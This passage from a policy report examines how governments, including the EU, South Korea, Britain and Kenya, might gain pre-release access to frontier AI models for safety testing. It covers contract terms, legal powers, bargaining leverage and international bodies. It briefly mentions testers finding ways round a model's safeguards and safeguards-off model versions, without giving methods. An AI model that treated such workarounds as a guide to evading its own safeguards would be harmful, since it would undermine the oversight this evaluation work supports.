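| Security | Accounts that expire, records of every session, and no more permissions than the task needs |
| Timing | 20 business days, counted from the day the connection works |
| Safeguards-off versions | Only for tests that need them, through a controlled account or on site |
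| Cost | Each side pays its own staff; the developer supplies an agreed amount of computing |
| Liability | Each side answers for what it controls, up to a fixed sum |
| Publication | The developer may remove defined secrets but not unwelcome findings |
| Appeal | First to a named senior executive, then to the developer's board |
| Withdrawal | Written notice and reasons, with immediate suspension only for a security emergency |

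The American order could serve as a template for the security terms. Its conditions for the government's early access, quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, protection of intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A developer that has already written clauses on these subjects for the US government could adapt them for the Kenyan or Japanese government.

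The contract should also specify what happens if time runs out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* raises this question about Washington's 30-day review. A foreign institute might ask to keep its access after launch until it has finished the agreed tests, so that it could report a fault while the developer could still patch the product. If the developer changed the model substantially during testing, the institute would need extra time to repeat the most important tests.

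Liability may be the hardest contract term for a small state. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), about the British cyber tests that went wrong last summer, points out that models can cause harm even when nobody deliberately misuses them. If a model attacked a Brazilian company during a Kenyan test, the company might sue the developer, the institute or both, and foreign courts might not let it sue a government. The contract should therefore settle who investigates, who warns the victim and who pays. Few finance ministries would accept unlimited liability for a system that a company built, and a developer would not want to pay for damage caused by an institute's badly secured test network.

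Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive details from what the evaluator publishes, and leaving the evaluator in control of the rest. The evaluator would also state whether the removals affected its conclusions. Freedom of information law may force a government to release documents that a private evaluator could keep secret, as it did with Australia's briefing on Anthropic. The institute should promise to warn the developer of any request for such documents and give it time to object.

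An appeal could oblige the developer to explain why it withheld something and to have a more senior person review the decision, but it would not let an institute compel access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that serious concerns should go to the board if executives don't resolve them, and eventually to a government body. For a foreign institute, that body might belong to the host state, which could have its own reasons to side with the developer.

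No contract between a developer and an institute can bind the White House. If Washington asked a developer to stop, as it did in September, a good contract could still require the developer to tell the institute immediately and let it keep and use the results it already had.

Cost affects which design a state can choose. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes that government-funded American research centres assess models for the NSA. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and planning for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. That works out at $1 million to $5 million per evaluation, including set-up costs. These are American prices for classified work, but they help explain why Kenya might prefer a remote account or a secondment over a secure laboratory of its own.

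### Could published criteria cover foreign institutes?

Liu's other proposal concerns the American order's undefined trusted partners. Liu wants NIST to write criteria for choosing them, with advice from the NSA and CISA and after public comment. An applicant would have to:

- contribute significantly to a critical infrastructure sector, and name a specific use for early access
- be able to protect its access to the model
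- produce a security benefit for the public that matches its own commercial advantage
- record its use of the model and take responsibility for it

An applicant could have a business relationship with the developer, but could not be chosen because of it. NIST would publish the criteria, and partners would have to requalify periodically. Liu estimates the cost at $2.5 million initially and less than $1 million a year afterwards.

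CISA's experience supports publishing the criteria for access. In 2021 the agency set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brought together government, industry and international organisations, but it never published clear criteria for membership. The first members were mostly large cloud, telecoms and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join. Published criteria would let a small hospital group or power company prepare an application, and would make favouritism easier to spot. Officials would still have a good deal of discretion, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a bank's commercial gain matches the public benefit, and "significant" can be interpreted in many ways.

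Liu wrote the list with American infrastructure companies in mind, and only part of it would work for a foreign safety institute. The rules on security and record-keeping could apply almost unchanged. The rule on commercial advantage would have to become one on conflicts of interest, because although an institute doesn't sell anything, its parent ministry may be funding a competitor of the model's developer, as South Korea's does.

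The infrastructure requirement would exclude most institutes, since they do not run power grids or hospitals. A better criterion would be whether the institute can find something that existing evaluators are likely to miss. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, considers outside assessors particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. Fraud in Kiswahili could qualify as specialised. The applicant would also have to prove that it can test models well, which Liu's list does not require because the list covers organisations that will use the model.

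Someone would have to check the institute's security, but American officials cannot inspect a ministry in Nairobi or Singapore unless its government invites them. The two governments could agree on joint inspections, or let AISI or another experienced institute carry them out. The US government would also need a separate category for testers, who may need a different version of the model and more time than trusted partners get.

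Criteria of this kind could make it easier for developers to offer access. A company that admitted Singapore could tell Japan or Australia which requirements they still had to meet, rather than having to defend a choice among friendly governments. But NIST could also publish a requirement that only close intelligence allies can meet. Kenya, for example, would then know why it was ineligible but still be unable to test the model. An institute that met every criterion would also need a developer willing to admit it.

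## Can states obtain access by law or by bargaining?

The European Union has gone furthest in making access a legal duty. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse to give its testers access to a model. The duty is much less certain for unreleased models than for those already on sale.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Act's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't contain enough information to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the Office is investigating a risk to the whole Union, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists.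 The Office must first consult a board of member states, and its request for access must include its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

The detailed rules allow deeper access than AISI or CAISI is publicly known to have had. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a request may cover:

- the source code and the weights
- the machines that host the model
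- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- everything that the developer's own employees can reach

The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging what the testers do. That would keep the test questions secret, which an ordinary remote account cannot do. It would also remove the record that might reveal a stolen password, so the Commission would have to watch its own accounts closely. In comments on the draft rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Commission cannot detect systemic risks without deep access.

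Outside experts can do the testing for the Commission, which may keep a standing list of them. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A foreign institute that had signed an agreement with Anthropic might therefore have to explain it. An appointed expert works for the Commission under a duty of confidentiality, so a foreign institute could not freely share the findings with its own government. Only the Commission can order this testing, so France or Germany could not use the power for its own tests.

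### Does the right apply before release?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, an annotated copy of the law. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission may not demand a model until it is on sale. The Commission could answer that its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and that developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The powers are too new for anyone to be confident which reading the courts would accept.

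The Commission also has an emergency power to keep a model off the European market, even before launch, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A company with a blocked launch would have a strong reason to offer testing, though the power does not include a right to test. The Commission also needs the evidence before it can act. Without having tested the model, it would have to rely on the developer's documents, a whistleblower or another institute's findings.

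Most of the testing that the EU expects before a launch falls under its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* They commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. They also report to the AI Office on each new model, normally by the time it goes on sale. After launch, they are supposed to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

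The developer chooses these evaluators, and could satisfy the Code by picking either Singapore's institute or a private firm in California. Still, the commitment to access after launch may be the most useful part of European law for a foreign institute, which can use it to request a version of the model with its safeguards turned off without needing a treaty or a memorandum.

### Has the AI Office used its powers?

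Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The detailed rules on access followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

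It is unclear whether the AI Office has formally demanded a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve for when talks are not enough. A request might also stay confidential. The EU cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 after months of talks, and the public accounts mention no order from the AI Office, so this access does not show whether the Office issued one.

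### South Korea's weaker law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies whose models pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold, must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Officials can demand documents and inspect a company's premises if they suspect a breach. The Act does not give the Korean safety institute a right to run an unreleased model.

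The maximum fine is also far lower under the Korean law, at 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000. The European maximum would be US$300 million for a developer with a turnover of US$10 billion. A company that cooperates with Seoul is probably more concerned about its Korean customers than about the fine.

### Britain considers a law

Britain has experienced testers but no legal right of access to models. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants the government to close this gap along with nine others. It suggests that Britain may need to combine five approaches, including targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international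 convention. It also wants AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers protected and strengthened. That could be hard to combine with compulsion, because a developer under a legal order might provide only what the order required.

An earlier Commons committee made a similar request in May 2024. According to WiredGov, it wanted the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for testing before deployment. That would have cost almost nothing and needed no new law. In a House of Lords exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a member pointed out that Anthropic had released Fable 5 although AISI had found ways round the model's safeguards, and asked for a power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model before its release.

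The government's promises have become vaguer. In July 2025, a minister who was asked about mandatory testing before deployment replied that the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that records parliamentary business. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter came before the committee's report. The government would normally reply to the report within two months, by mid-January 2027.

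A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee notes, most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the EU has done, but it could not order a foreign company to keep selling there.

### When the developer leaves or its government objects

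Companies have withheld products from markets because of regulation. In 2024 Meta kept its image-capable Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, then brought it back with changes about four weeks later. Both disputes were about personal data, and a company can often resolve such disputes by changing a form or a setting, which is a smaller concession than handing over an unreleased model.

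A developer will tend to compare the cost of giving access with the profit it would lose by staying out of the market. Suppose that admitting one testing team costs US$10 million, counting staff time, security and the risk of a leak. If the developer makes US$1 billion a year in profit from a market, it would lose US$10 million after about four days out of that market. Losing the same amount would take about five weeks if the annual profit were US$100 million, and five years if it were US$2 million. These figures are invented, but differences of this size are realistic, and they explain why the same law could work in the European Union and fail in Kenya.

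A ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Its banks and software companies lose a tool that competitors abroad can use, and its own testers lose access to the released model as well as the unreleased one. The threat of a ban is most credible when customers can switch to another strong model.

The host state is a harder obstacle. In June the United States stopped Anthropic from serving any foreign users. If the US government forbade OpenAI to give the Commission a model that EU law required it to hand over, OpenAI would be very unlikely to break American law. It could instead pay the EU fine or withdraw the model from Europe. The Commission could keep the model off the market, which would give Europeans some protection, but its testers still would not see the model. The Commission would also have to consider the effect on trade with the United States, since the Trump administration has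 threatened tariffs over European digital rules before.

### What each state can bargain with

The EU, South Korea and Kenya have different things to offer or withhold. The populations and economies below are rounded.

| | EU | South Korea | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 450 million | 52 million | More than 50 million |
| Annual economic output | US$20 trillion | US$1.9 trillion | US$0.1 trillion |
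| Place in the supply chain | The Netherlands' ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips | Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory in AI chips | Workers who label and check training data |
| Testing skill | AI Office helped run the Network's hacking tests; can hire experts | Has built its own test environment | Writes and grades tests in Kiswahili |

Of the three, only the EU could plausibly use access to its market to force developers to submit unreleased models for testing. Its position in the chip supply chain looks like an even stronger source of leverage, but the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines and has mostly coordinated those controls with Washington. Using them against American companies to obtain a model test would be a very large escalation.

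South Korea has the same trouble on a smaller scale. American AI companies and Korean makers of memory chips depend on each other for supply and orders. Samsung is also bringing Claude into its offices, so a dispute could hurt it as both a supplier and a customer. Seoul would do better to ask for access as part of a broader negotiation about investment and chips, where a few weeks with a model would be a modest request.

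Kenya can stop a product on its own territory, as it did in 2023 when it suspended Worldcoin, an eye-scanning project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had co-founded. But a developer with few paying customers in Kenya could leave without losing much, and companies can move labelling work to another country. Kenya's strongest offer is its skill with Kiswahili, which gives a developer that wants to sell across East Africa a reason to cooperate. Kenya would probably lose that benefit if it presented its request as a threat.

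### Could states negotiate together?

Small states have more bargaining power as a group. If twenty countries each brought the developer in the example above US$2 million a year, together they would be worth US$40 million a year. Losing all of them for three months would cost the developer US$10 million, as much as giving access. If they sent one joint team, the developer would also have only one team to vet and support.

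However, the bloc would have to stay united. Britain already has some access and would risk losing it by joining a boycott. Japan, Australia and South Korea have agreements with developers that they may hope to improve by negotiating alone. A company could offer one member a good private deal, leaving the others with less leverage. The EU avoids this problem because its members have already given the Commission the power to act for all of them, which took years of legislation.

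A looser group formed during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led a declaration calling for binding international government oversight of frontier models. More than 20 countries and the EU signed it (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Singapore joined, and The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese did too. Neither account mentions a joint demand for access to models. The signatories could still agree on one, perhaps starting with a standard contract that each would ask developers to sign.

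The Network would be an easier place to start, because its members already share methods and include Britain and the United States. An institute with early access could run test sets supplied by other members. But the Network has no power over any company, and the United States could object as a member. Other members could soon expect, at most, some results on unreleased models, without being able to query the models themselves.

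### A global body and a convention

On 12 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). He accepted that a binding global framework may be realistic only over time, and recommended independent governing boards and mandatory audits for frontier developers in the meantime (AsiaOne, 2026, *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption*). In August he had already said that rivalry between the major powers was making it harder to agree on common rules (Leow, 2026, *NDR 2026*).

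An audit does not necessarily include testing before release. Auditors might check a company's procedures once a year without testing a new model, and Wong, as reported, did not say whether audits would include such tests. His foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations on 26 September for rigorous testing before deployment and for giving every state a meaningful stake. He named a UN framework convention as one option but did not specify who would do the testing, at least in Garekar's account.

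He also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an AI institution. IAEA inspectors come from many countries but work for the agency, and a state can refuse an individual inspector. If an AI agency worked the same way, a Kenyan expert might examine an unreleased American model as an international official. Kenya's government would get the agency's conclusions, perhaps in summary, and the US government could refuse particular inspectors. This might be a fair deal for a state with a small team, since the agency could pay for the secure building and computing.

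Wong's most immediate proposal is much more modest. On 28 October he suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that other countries and companies could learn from serious failures (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). Members would receive reports only after something had gone wrong, but the information would be useful for defence, and companies could take part without giving anyone access to a model.

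The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. This is a parliamentary inquiry, so the government has not committed itself to the plan. The G20 has the advantage of including both main host states, along with the EU and South Korea. Singapore is not a member, though hosts often invite it, and Kenya is represented only through the African Union. The committee did not promise access to models in its announcement, and a convention would need detailed rules to provide it. The UN's 1992 climate convention is a discouraging precedent, because its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005.

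*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) sets out a more detailed scheme, in which an International AI Organisation would certify states and each state would regulate the companies under its authority. A state whose regulation fell below the agreed standard would lose its certificate. Certified states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from that state, and stop exporting specialised chips to it. The aviation and shipping agencies work in a partly similar way, by checking how well governments enforce shared rules.

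The scheme's main attraction for states without a frontier developer is that it would use the combined trade of many countries. But it would not give those states a model to test. The organisation would check whether the American regulator did its job, and a state such as Kenya would rely on the certificate. The threat to ban imports from a country without a certificate is also hard to believe if that country is the United States, since AI is now involved in a large share of American goods and services and few governments could do without them. The plan therefore needs at least one of the two main host states to join willingly, and that state could insist on weak standards.

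### What a state can do without early access

While these negotiations go on, a state can learn a good deal from open-weight models. Its testers can inspect the models' internal signals and repeat a test as often as they like, which is also the best preparation for working with an unreleased model later. But they will learn of the newest abilities months late and will learn nothing about the filters that protect a closed commercial product.

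An institute can test those filters from the day the product goes on sale, and can have its questions, accounts and graders ready beforehand. The Kenyan team in the earlier example needed 13 working days to set up, run and grade its fraud test, so if it began on launch day it would have results about two and a half weeks later. The developer could still repair the faults, but fraudsters would have had access to the model during that time. The safeguards would also hide the model's most dangerous abilities, unless the developer supplied a less protected version, as the EU's Code envisages. A ban like the one in June could end the test before it is finished.

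Relying on reports costs a government even less. It can read what developers and AISI publish, and ask for more under agreements like the one between Australia and Britain. It can also require companies that sell AI to its ministries to hand over their test results in confidence. But a government that only reads reports cannot rerun the tests or see what they omit, and the tests may not have covered its country's languages. A small institute could ask for a sample of transcripts along with the summary, which would at least let it check the grading.

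Building a national model is the most expensive substitute. South Korea is supporting several Korean foundation models, and France has the developer Mistral. A state with its own developer can examine a model at every stage of training, and its engineers learn skills that a safety institute needs. The state also has a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts it off. But training a frontier model costs far more than the £100 million that started AISI, and a state can't learn from its own model what OpenAI or Anthropic will release next month. If the national model is a year behind, testing it may only uncover dangers that foreign models already posed a year earlier.
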